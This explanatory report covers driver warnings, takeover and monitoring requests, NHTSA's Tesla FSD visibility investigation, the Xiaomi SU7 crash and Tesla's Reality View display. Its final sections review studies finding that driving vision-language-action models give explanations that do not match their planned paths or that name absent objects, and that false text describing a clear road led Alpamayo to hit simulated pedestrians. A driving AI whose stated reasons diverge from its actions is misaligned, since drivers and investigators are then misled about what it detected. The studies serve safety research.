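Pandey used vibration for the calmer of these two purposes. Participants played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulator while a Level 4 system, which needs no supervision, drove. Some felt vibration patterns, such as "Oncoming" and "Passing By", that stood for different road and traffic scenarios.

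People who felt the patterns answered more questions about the road correctly than people who did not, even though they looked at it less often. They did about as well at the game and did not find the vibrations disruptive. Their answers are stronger evidence of awareness than the self-ratings in the vibrating-vest experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Looking up less often is a benefit at Level 4 but would be a drawback at Level 2. A driver who had learned to follow traffic through signals from the seat would be the least likely to notice a stopped car that the sensors had missed.

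### Asking the driver to look first

A monitoring request tells the driver to watch the road because a takeover may be necessary soon. The driver does not have to take control unless a takeover request follows. A car can issue a monitoring request without detecting a hazard, because its position on a map is enough to show that it is approaching a crosswalk, an intersection or roadworks. The request can therefore come earlier than a collision warning.

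Lu (2020) compared takeover requests with and without an earlier monitoring request in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. Participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h. Each drive had five crosswalks, two of them with pedestrians. In one drive, a gong, the words "Please monitor" and a yellow eye icon came 12 seconds before each crosswalk. If pedestrians stepped out, the takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds before impact. In the other drive, participants got only the takeover request.

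| 38 drivers, pedestrians crossing | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road at the takeover request | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Average time to start braking | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Shortest time to collision, on average | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 20.6 | 26.5 |

A car slowing at 8 meters per second squared loses another 13 km/h if the driver brakes 0.44 seconds earlier. Many drivers also put their hands on the wheel, although the message included no instruction to do so. Drivers braked unnecessarily at only one of the 114 crosswalks where they got a monitoring request and no pedestrian appeared. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred having the requests.

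In a final drive, the car issued a monitoring request before a crosswalk but no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although all three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterward that they had been expecting a takeover request. The other drivers braked after 2.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.82 seconds the last time they had received both messages. All the drivers had read before the experiment that the car would issue a takeover request only if it detected the danger.

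The monitoring request got drivers to look at the road, but some still relied on the car to determine whether there was anything to respond to. Asking drivers to hold the wheel as well as watch might help. In an earlier simulator study that Lu cites, drivers who were asked to do both took over sooner, and fewer failed to intervene.

Lu's car was Level 3 and needed supervision only briefly. If a Level 2 car issued monitoring requests at crosswalks, its driver might come to believe they can stop watching the road between requests. Attention alerts avoid this problem because they respond to the driver's behavior rather than the location. Drivers might also stop responding after months of requests at empty crosswalks. Each drive in Lu's experiment lasted no more than about 14 minutes, but in another study that Lu cites, drivers began to ignore notices of low system confidence when these came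 often and needed no action.

### Showing the traffic as well as the takeover request

He and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, found that drivers similarly tended to wait for the car's request, and found a way to reduce this tendency. They put 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers in a simulated Level 2 car, with a word-matching task on a touchscreen as a distraction. In each of eight events, drivers could see trouble developing before it affected them. In one, the cars ahead came up behind a slow tractor and braked one after another, starting from the front.

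A third of the drivers had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another third also got takeover requests and bars on the windshield that showed how hard the car ahead could brake before exceeding the cruise control's limits. The last third had all of this plus a small diagram in the lower right of the windshield that showed the vehicles involved and the paths they might take.

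The researchers recorded whether drivers acted before each event, or at least moved a hand or foot into position. The odds that drivers did either were 2.6 times as high with the traffic diagram as with the basic display. The odds were lower by a factor of 3.8 with takeover requests and capability bars but no diagram than with the basic display. No driver in that group acted before an event, though some got ready and then waited for the request. The group was also slower to look at the signs of trouble and spent more time on the touchscreen task after those signs appeared.

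Yet the takeover requests made driving safer when drivers had to act. Drivers with requests and capability bars then kept longer time gaps to the vehicle ahead than drivers with the basic display, and drivers with the diagram kept the longest gaps. Drivers were most satisfied with the car that had only requests and bars. A carmaker that chose a display by customer satisfaction could therefore pick the one that most discouraged drivers from thinking ahead.

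The diagram in the experiment had advantages that one in a real car might lack. The simulator supplied perfect information and showed only the vehicles that mattered to the coming conflict, so the diagram nearly gave drivers the answer. A real car would need data from other vehicles and the road to produce the same diagram. The takeover requests also never failed during the experiment, which gave drivers good reason to wait for them. No group had the diagram without the requests, so the experiment did not measure how much the diagram would have helped on its own.

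### Saying what the car is doing, and why

When a car brakes by itself, it can announce the action ("Car is braking") or the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested these messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered a 12-kilometer course themselves, in a car that braked automatically for obstacles and jaywalkers. One group heard the action, one heard the reason, one heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and one heard no message.

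Drivers who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing no message. Drivers accepted the car more readily when it gave a reason, but those who heard both messages felt the most anxious and annoyed, according to the researchers. The scores for these feelings are hard to interpret because the paper defines higher scores as more positive but reports a higher average for the drivers who heard both.

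Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" led drivers to see the car as responsible, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. The combined message, they argue, gave drivers too much to process and made them anxious, even though it helped them drive more safely. The evidence for the safety benefit is weak. Of six driving measures, which included collisions and missed stop signs, only running over the edge of the road differed significantly between the groups, and one difference among six could be due to chance. The students were also doing most of the driving, so the result may not hold for someone who is only supervising.

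Later work supports keeping drivers informed more than it supports any particular wording. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, covers two simulator experiments with voice alerts and two experiments on public roads with a visual display. In all four, drivers strongly preferred to know what was going on, and advance alerts eased their anxiety. But too much information overwhelmed them because they could not process several messages at once.

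Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. The study used a talking car in a driving simulator, as Newman describes in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* But higher trust does not show that people would handle a hazard better. In the Toronto experiment, the drivers who prepared least for trouble also trusted their car more than drivers with the basic display did.

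Studies that compare describing the hazard with telling the driver what to do have conflicting results. Chu and colleagues cite one study of 24 drivers who responded slightly faster to instructions, and another of 21 who responded slightly faster to descriptions. Neither difference was clearly significant. Chu and colleagues suggest that the channel may explain the conflict, since a message that is obvious as a familiar icon may be hard to understand as an unfamiliar vibration.

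### When the display is the distraction

A richer display can make a takeover request clearer without improving the driver's awareness of the traffic. In *Designing HMIs for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Aghaei (2022) redesigned a display that had confused people in road tests. The original had a picture of the car and its surroundings, a takeover icon and three beeps. The new version added a map, a text panel, status icons, an audio message and a progress bar that counted down to the takeover.

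Twenty people watched 45-second videos of an intersection and a highway lane change, with the display on a tablet to the right of the screen, and pressed a button to take over. With the original display, 13 of them missed the takeover request. Many did not understand the icon, and a few mistook it for a seat-belt light. With the new display, one person missed the request, and 11 took over before it because they expected it. People also rated the same beeps as much more effective with the new display, because the beeps meant little to them without clear text.

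Participants scored similarly with the two displays on most questions about the traffic, but with the new one they were significantly worse at reporting how many vehicles had passed through the intersection. Eight participants said there was too much information, and ten complained about the position of the tablet, which they had to turn their heads to see. Aghaei blamed the worse result on the tablet's position, the clutter and the distraction they caused.

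The new display did not reliably make the reason for a takeover clear either. For the lane change, 89 percent of people understood the reason with the new display and nobody did with the original. But at the busier intersection, 60 percent understood it with the original and only 40 percent with the new display. Two participants could not tell whether the audio message was describing what the car was about to do or telling them to do it. In a moving car, a driver who mistook an instruction to brake for a description might wait for the car to brake instead of braking.

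Watching a video is much easier than supervising a car, and the countdown depended on knowing about the takeover well in advance. A map can provide advance notice of an intersection but not of a stopped car that the sensors have missed.

Aghaei's results seem to contradict those from Toronto, where extra information about the traffic helped. This may be because the Toronto diagram was on the windshield and showed only what was relevant to the traffic conflict, while Aghaei's display was off to the side and included buildings and roads. No one has tested the same content in both positions, so it is unclear whether moving the display, removing the clutter or doing both would have helped.

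## Warnings that come late or never

In experiments on warning displays, a simulator usually supplies perfect information about the hazard. A production car has only what its own sensors detect, so the driver may get no message, a late one, or one about the wrong object, place or degree of danger. The message may also describe the state of the car when the driver needs to know about the road.

### Where the mismatches start

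Each mismatch can be traced to a stage of the driving software. The examples below all involve a car stopped in the lane ahead.

| Mismatch | Where it starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Sensing, detection or the alert threshold | Glare washes out the camera image, and the software never registers the stopped car |
| Late message | Detection | The software registers the car only from 15 meters away |
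| Wrong object | Classification | The software takes the car for a road sign |
| Wrong place | Path prediction | The road curves, and the software places the car on the shoulder |
| Wrong urgency | Estimate of time to collision, or alert design | A silent yellow icon appears when the driver has to brake at once |
| Wrong subject | Choice of message | The screen reports a camera problem but not the stopped car |

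Drivers usually cannot tell which stage failed. If the software detects a stopped car but wrongly places it on the shoulder, the driver gets no warning, just as if the sensors had missed the car. A late warning often means that the software missed the hazard at first and detected it only at close range, as in the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia.

Software can underestimate how urgent a hazard is if it ignores the braking of the car ahead. Suppose a car is 40 meters behind another and closing at 5 meters per second. At that constant closing speed, they would collide in 8 seconds. If the car ahead has just begun braking at 6 meters per second squared, they would collide in 2.9 seconds, but the software might show only a mild caution or nothing.

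### Why a missed hazard produces no warning

Collision warning software calculates a confidence score only for objects it has detected. If it fails to detect a car in the lane, it responds as it would to an empty lane, calculating no time to collision and issuing no alert.

How much this silence should worry a driver depends on how often the system misses things. If p is the probability that there is a hazard ahead and m is the probability that the system misses it, then, leaving false alarms aside,

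probability of a hazard despite silence = pm / (pm + (1 − p))

Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 contains a hazard. If the system misses 1 percent of hazards in clear weather, the chance that a stretch with no warning contains one is about one in a million. If low sun raises the miss rate to 90 percent, the chance rises to about one in 11,000, but the driver still hears no warning.

Degradation detection software checks whether the car's sensors can still detect their surroundings well enough. In effect, it estimates whether m has risen, which it can do without finding the hazard. It can check the camera image for white areas where the sun has overwhelmed the sensor, low contrast, or lane lines that fade out closer to the car than usual. In a car with several kinds of sensor, the software can also compare their data. If the radar is tracking a vehicle that does not appear in the camera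 data, one of the two is probably wrong.

A visibility alert can come earlier than a collision warning because it does not have to wait for an object to appear. Suppose fog limits the camera's range to 60 meters. At 65 mph, anything the camera picks up is at most 2.1 seconds away. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs 3.6 seconds' warning to stop, so even a perfect collision warning would come too late. An alert on entering the fog could help if the driver then slowed to about 45 mph, the highest speed at which that driver could stop within 60 meters.

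Degradation detection can fail. If it relies on the same camera as the driving software, it has to detect a bad image from that image alone, and thin fog can look like a pale, empty road. As with a collision warning, setting the alert threshold to reduce misses also increases false alarms.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Just after 5 p.m. in late November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and killed one of them, a 71-year-old woman, at the scene, according to the police account that KQED published. The Tesla was using FSD. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that sun glare had caused the earlier collision too. People as well as cameras were therefore having trouble seeing.

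This was one of four crashes that led NHTSA to open preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024. All four cars had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes an evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles to assess whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The vehicle count includes every car that could have the alleged defect, and NHTSA has not concluded that they do.

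NHTSA's investigation now focuses on the warning. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as the degradation detection system's failure to recognize that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

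The driving software lost track of the vehicle, and the degradation software did not warn in time that this could happen. Both depend on the cameras, so glare that impairs one may well impair the other.

Tesla has relied on cameras alone since it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and it introduced degradation detection as part of that change. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that radar had come to add more noise than information, although he conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone. Ordinary radar might not have prevented the Arizona crash, because it has trouble with stopped vehicles. It could still have helped FSD track moving vehicles, since glare does not affect radar, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera.

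### Tesla's update

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

Even if that claim is right, it is modest, because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and the analysis includes no likely effect on the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was concerned that the system might fail to warn drivers both before and after the update.

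Tesla has also tried to improve the camera images. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If it works, it would remove one reason for an alert, but it would probably do less about fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera. A year later, Tesla executives said the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, according to Transport Topics.

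Nine crashes are too few to show how often degradation detection fails, and the count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that involved FSD. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times FSD warned drivers early enough, which the published summaries do not give.

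### What NHTSA wants to know about the alerts

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes "indicate that the drivers may have been unaware" either that FSD had met conditions it could not handle or that they were responsible for stepping in. It does not say how many drivers fell into each group.

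A timely alert could have helped drivers who did not know the cameras were impaired, but drivers who misunderstood their own role would have needed clearer information before the trip. The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Tesla's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each one implies more capability than FSD has.

Several of the requests ask for time intervals, which would help show where a late warning lost its time:

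| Interval | What it would show |
|---|---|
| From the moment glare, fog or dust comes into view until the software recognizes it | How quickly degradation detection works |
| From recognition until the software decides to keep driving or switch off | How long the system takes to act on a known problem |
| From first detection until any alert to the driver | How long the driver goes without information the software already has |
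| From the alert until FSD switches off | How much time the driver gets to take over |
| From the last visibility alert until the crash | Whether the driver in that crash had time to respond |

The first four items describe how FSD is supposed to behave, and NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD cannot recognize. The fifth item applies to each crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before it. NHTSA had already asked for this item in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), using a 30-second window.

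Both letters also ask Tesla to separate alerts that drivers could see or hear from those that stayed inside the system. If an internal alert came well before a crash, the software had recognized the problem but had not warned the driver, a failure that better cameras would not fix.

For each crash, NHTSA wants video from the car, a simulation of what the screen would have displayed just before and during the crash, and a rendering of the path FSD planned to take. These could distinguish failures that look identical from outside the car. If the simulated screen shows an empty lane, the software had probably missed the other vehicle, and a driver who glanced at the screen could have been falsely reassured. If it shows the other vehicle with the planned path running through it, the software had detected the vehicle but not responded correctly.

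The request also covers a 2024 change in which Tesla switched the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent alert. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as frequent alerts in conditions FSD could handle. NHTSA asked for any studies behind the decision, counts of the degradation software's correct and incorrect alerts, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the software's training data, and any increase in missed detections after Tesla tried to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

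Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but the contents are not public and the title alone does not establish that.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on crash data and screen recreations, driver alerts, and the radar document. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an overview from October, lists no outcome for the case. Some of the evidence may never become public. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response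 to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says no public version exists.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

After a fatal crash in China, the manufacturer published a timeline of its own. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 sedan hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. The car was using its supervised Navigate on Autopilot system. Xiaomi released these times three days later:

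| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31 percent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The brake pedal is at 38 percent |
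| 22:44:26–22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, and the impact came one to three seconds later. The warning therefore came about two to four seconds before the impact, allowing for rounding.

At 116 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs a warning 3.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. A driver who reacts in one second, as this one apparently did, needs 3.3 seconds. The warning may therefore have come too late for anyone to stop. If it came four seconds before impact, braking hard from the moment of takeover could in theory have stopped the car in time, but the driver pressed the pedal only about a third of the way. Slowing to 97 km/h still removed about 30 percent of the car's kinetic energy.

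Unlike the drivers in many of the Tesla crashes, this driver received a warning about the obstacle, but it came late. The two earlier messages concerned the driver's attention, and the second came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning. Xiaomi's timeline does not include when the sensors first detected the roadworks or the barrier, so it is impossible to tell whether the delay arose in detection, in classification or at the alert threshold.

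Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals.

### Hazards outside the trained categories

Lists like Xiaomi's reflect how developers train detection software, using images in which people have labeled cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other common objects. When an object is outside those categories, such as a fallen ladder or a loose cow, the software may treat it as background and give no warning. It may also assign the object to the nearest category and predict the wrong movement. For example, if it classifies a cow as a parked car, it may fail to predict that the cow will walk into the lane.

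Degradation detection is little help here, because the camera image may be clear. Some systems are instead designed to detect any object in the car's path, whatever its type. They can warn of an "obstacle" without identifying it, which leaves the driver to find out what it is. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is well suited to this kind of detection, but the standard SU7 that crashed in Anhui did not have it.

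Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, propose a way to help drivers find such an object quickly. Their concern is that a driver who looks up suddenly may fixate on the most eye-catching thing in view, and miss other dangers or even steer toward it. The proposed system would work in four steps:

1. An anomaly detector, which looks for anything unlike the training data, locates the unlabeled hazard.
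2. A camera inside the car tracks where the driver is looking.
3. Software maps the parts of the scene that matter to the hazard, such as a pedestrian or another car that limits the driver's options, and plots a route for the driver's eyes through them to the hazard.
4. A head-up display projects markers along the route, moving to the next one when the driver's gaze reaches the last. Colors, pulsing and sounds signal the urgency.

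The idea addresses a weakness of plain alarms, but Shleibik and colleagues have not yet built a prototype or tested it on drivers. The stops along the route could also delay the driver's attention from reaching the hazard. If a driver spent a third of a second on each of two other road users first, a car at 70 mph would travel about 21 meters. That delay might be worthwhile with ten seconds to spare, but with three it would probably be better to point straight at the hazard.

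The proposal also assumes that the anomaly detector works. The markers can guide a driver only to something the detector has found, so the driver would still get no warning of a hazard it misses. Unusual but harmless things, such as plastic bags, odd shadows and steam from manholes, could also set off many false alarms.

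## Whether displays and explanations match the driving software

NHTSA has asked Tesla to re-create the on-screen display for each FSD crash because the display may show what the driving software had detected. How well it does so depends on how the car produces it. The same problem arises with driving software that produces explanations in words.

### From a shared list of objects to separate outputs

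In the older, modular design of driving software, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Other modules predict where those objects will go and plan a path around them. The surroundings display, which shows the road users and lanes around the car, uses the same list. If perception misses a stopped car, the planner doesn't account for it and the display doesn't show it. A driver who sees the car through the windshield but not on the display therefore has good reason to brake.

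Tesla's software had separate object detection and planning components in 2022. Not Tesla App's *2022.45.10 Official Tesla Release Notes* lists improvements to each. The screen also showed the plan, with text for upcoming maneuvers, moving chevrons for slowdowns and a solid line where the car would stop.

Tesla's display did not completely match its driving software. A display can show only the types of object its designers have prepared, such as the pedestrians, bicycles and dogs in Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*. Not Tesla App's *Tesla may release more detailed vehicle visualizations soon* cautions that the drawings were not tied to what the car could detect and react to. The car might therefore brake for an object that the display did not show.

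An end-to-end network has no such list. Developers train it as a whole to turn camera images into a path, and its intermediate steps produce only large sets of numbers, called features, that summarize the scene. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that this removes the hand-designed connections between modules and lets developers improve everything together. But this design leaves nothing to draw on the screen, so developers have to train a second output that turns the features into a picture.

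The steering doesn't have to depend on that second output, so the car could drive exactly as before if engineers deleted it. The screen might show a stopped car while the planned path runs straight through it, because the path output gives too little weight to the features that represent the stopped car. The path might also swerve around something the screen doesn't show.

### Tesla's Reality View

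On November 21, 2026, Tesla began sending FSD v15 to early-access users. Its new display, Reality View, is a realistic moving picture of the street from a virtual camera above the car. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Reality View needs less computing power and is "replacing all of the explicit model signals into a single end-to-end visualization." Those signals probably include the object detections behind the old display, which, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla ukazuje, co její jízdní asistent plánuje udělat*, drew what the network had recognized.

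Elon Musk describes Reality View as real-time AI video generation with no game engine. Tesla uses a large "world model" to generate realistic driving scenes for training, and the car runs a much smaller version. According to Musk's posts, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the smaller model works from the recent output of Tesla's vision encoder, the network that turns camera images into features. FSD uses the same encoder.

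News reports disagree about how closely the display is tied to the driving software. Teslarati says the model that steers the car also produces the picture, while Auto.cz describes a separate network with about a billion parameters that uses the same camera data. Musk's description fits a shared encoder followed by a separate picture generator.

A shared encoder would provide some assurance, because if glare kept a stopped car out of the features, the picture would probably lack it too. But a generator fills gaps with whatever is plausible, and Auto.cz reports that this one derives each frame from the one before, so it could keep drawing a vehicle that the cameras had lost, or draw one that was never there. A car in the picture also shows at most that the features contained enough information to draw it. The software may not have taken the car into account when planning the path. For example,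 Auto.cz says a crosswalk may appear on the screen without the driver being able to tell whether FSD is allowing for it. For investigators, a re-created Reality View screen would be weaker evidence of what FSD had detected than a re-creation of the old display.

The display also shows the planned route, arrows for upcoming turns and the chosen parking space. This could be more useful than realistic scenery because a driver can override a turn before the car makes it. Tesla says the display lets drivers see and control what FSD is planning, but does not specify in the release notes whether the drawn route is the exact path sent to the steering.

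The picture also lags behind the road, by about a second according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* and by a fraction of a second according to Auto.cz. Musk blames limited computing power and expects to cut the delay by about 35 percent. If the delay is now a full second, the car would still travel about 20 meters at 70 mph during the shortened delay.

No one has published an independent test of whether Reality View matches FSD's driving. The public evidence comes from early users. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes an owner who could see which parking space FSD had picked. Teslarati's reviewer found the trees and buildings convincing but thought the signs made it clear that the picture was generated. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) reports that some owners are confused about which objects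 the car sees, and argues that the picture is no replacement for the old data display. A proper test would place known obstacles on a closed course and record, over many runs, whether each one appeared on the screen and whether the car responded to it.

### Driving models that give reasons in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and produces a path for the car. Nvidia's Alpamayo, one of the most studied, might generate "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" and then plot 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. A language model generates the sentence, and a second network produces the path from both the sentence and what the model has extracted from the images.

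Nvidia developed Alpamayo as a step toward Level 4, but a supervised car could show its driver similar explanations. Explanations can raise drivers' trust, so a false one could lead a driver to expect a response that the car does not make.

Nvidia trains its driving model so that the reasoning it writes matches the path it plans. The model first learns from recorded drives that people and software have labeled with a driving decision and its visible causes, a format Nvidia calls a "Chain of Causation". Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model, for a good path, and for agreement between the two. To check agreement, software reduces both the reasoning and the path to simple labels, such as "stop" or "turn left", and compares them. Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37 percent.

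This reward checks the maneuver but not the reason. A model that writes "Stop because the light is red" passes if the path stops, even if there is no traffic light. The words and the path may also agree because both respond to the same image, without either influencing the other. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cautions that producing a path after some reasoning does not show that the reasoning caused it.

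### How to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it names what led to the action. Researchers can test this by removing the named object from the camera images and running the model again.

Suppose a car is traveling at 45 mph, or about 20 meters per second. Its driving model outputs "Stop for the stopped car ahead" and plans a path that ends 60 meters away. Researchers then erase the stopped car from every image. If that car was the only reason to stop, the new path should maintain the original speed and cover about 128 meters in 6.4 seconds.

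| New explanation | New path | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the car | Continues for 128 meters | The car influenced both the words and the path |
| Still mentions the car | Continues for 128 meters | The car influenced the path, but the model wrote its reason without checking the image |
| Does not mention the car | Still stops at 60 meters | The words follow the scene, but something else made the car stop |
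| Still mentions the car | Still stops at 60 meters | The car influenced neither |

Even in the first case, the sentence may have had no effect on the path, because the image could have changed each of them separately. To test this, researchers change the sentence but keep the images the same. If they change it to "The road is clear, keep going" and the path still stops, the sentence has little effect on the driving.

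The path can stay the same even when the explanation is true. For example, a red light just beyond the stopped car could make the model stop even after the car is erased. Poor editing can also spoil the test by leaving traces of the car, such as its shadow or the glow of its taillights. If the explanation cites an object that doesn't exist, researchers can't run the test because there is nothing to erase.

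### What happens when the object disappears

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the removal test on scenes from Nvidia's collection of real drives. They erased objects named in the output of three driving models: 157 for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for the earlier Alpamayo-R1, and 104 for AutoVLA. They checked the edits by hand and discarded scenes where traces of the object remained.

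The new explanations consistently left out the erased object, so the results fell in the first and third rows of the table. But the path did not always change to match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such cases but don't report how often they occurred.

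Alpamayo 1.5's original, unedited paths matched the side stated in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on another dataset.

The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car, not the lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using an example with a trash bin. The car moved left within its lane as stated, but the path ended 6.6 meters to the right because the road curved right.

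Yu and colleagues compared paths with the road. They used 150 explanations that Alpamayo 1.5 gave in simulated scenes built from real drives. They set aside 50 explanations that were unsupported by the scene, unsafe or illogical. In 26 of the remaining 100, the path did not carry out the stated maneuver. That left 74 of the 150, about half, that were both sound and matched by the path. The researchers had chosen scenes for variety, so the share could be quite different in everyday driving.

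### What happens when the words change

Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the models' explanations while leaving the images alone. They measured how far the path moved, averaged over all its points, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. The remainder is the effect of the meaning:

effect of meaning = shift after changed meaning − shift after rewording

Reversing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 meters on this measure, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 meters. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to deleting the text or replacing it with filler than to changing its meaning.

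The words had a stronger effect in *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's autonomous-vehicle lab that used the driving simulator CARLA. While Alpamayo 1.5 drove on an empty road, the researchers repeatedly gave it text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, it had traveled 20 meters less than normal.

In the reverse test, the text falsely described the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the center of the lane in three of four. Without the false text, it always stopped. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, probably because the stopped car was so prominent in the images.

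In a third study, *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) swapped in contradictory explanations and found that Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change at all, but they tried this on only one scene.

These results are compatible if the words matter most when the images are hard to interpret. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real roads, so CARLA's artificial scenes were unfamiliar to it, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the effects they measured as an upper limit. But real roads can also be hard to see in fog or glare, when a driver would most need a correct explanation.

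Agreement between a model's explanations and its actions can be misleading. In most situations, explanations from ORION, which had trained on CARLA scenes, matched its speed changes better than Alpamayo's matched its own. But when the researchers took an explanation that made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, the car slowed by the same amount. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much as the original explanation did.

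Chembu and colleagues' main experiment suggests a similar gap between what models say about driving and how they drive. They asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, 7,285 questions about the causes of a car's behavior. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four scored below chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting the car's path (a correlation of −0.1). This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than the removal test, because the questions did not test the explanations the models gave for their own driving.

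### Explanations that name things that are not there

Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often explanations mentioned something absent from the scene. Each test had only one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, which made invented objects easy to identify.

| Share of explanations naming absent things | ORION | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 50–72% | 17–19% |
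| Pedestrian crossing | 32–55% | 2–4% |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 0–31% | 0% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 2–39% | 1–22% |

The ranges cover different distances from the pedestrian or car. Alpamayo's rates might be lower on the real roads it was trained for, but that caveat does not apply to ORION. ORION also made mistakes about real objects. Within 10 meters of a red light, it gave the right color in only 54 percent of the explanations that mentioned the light.

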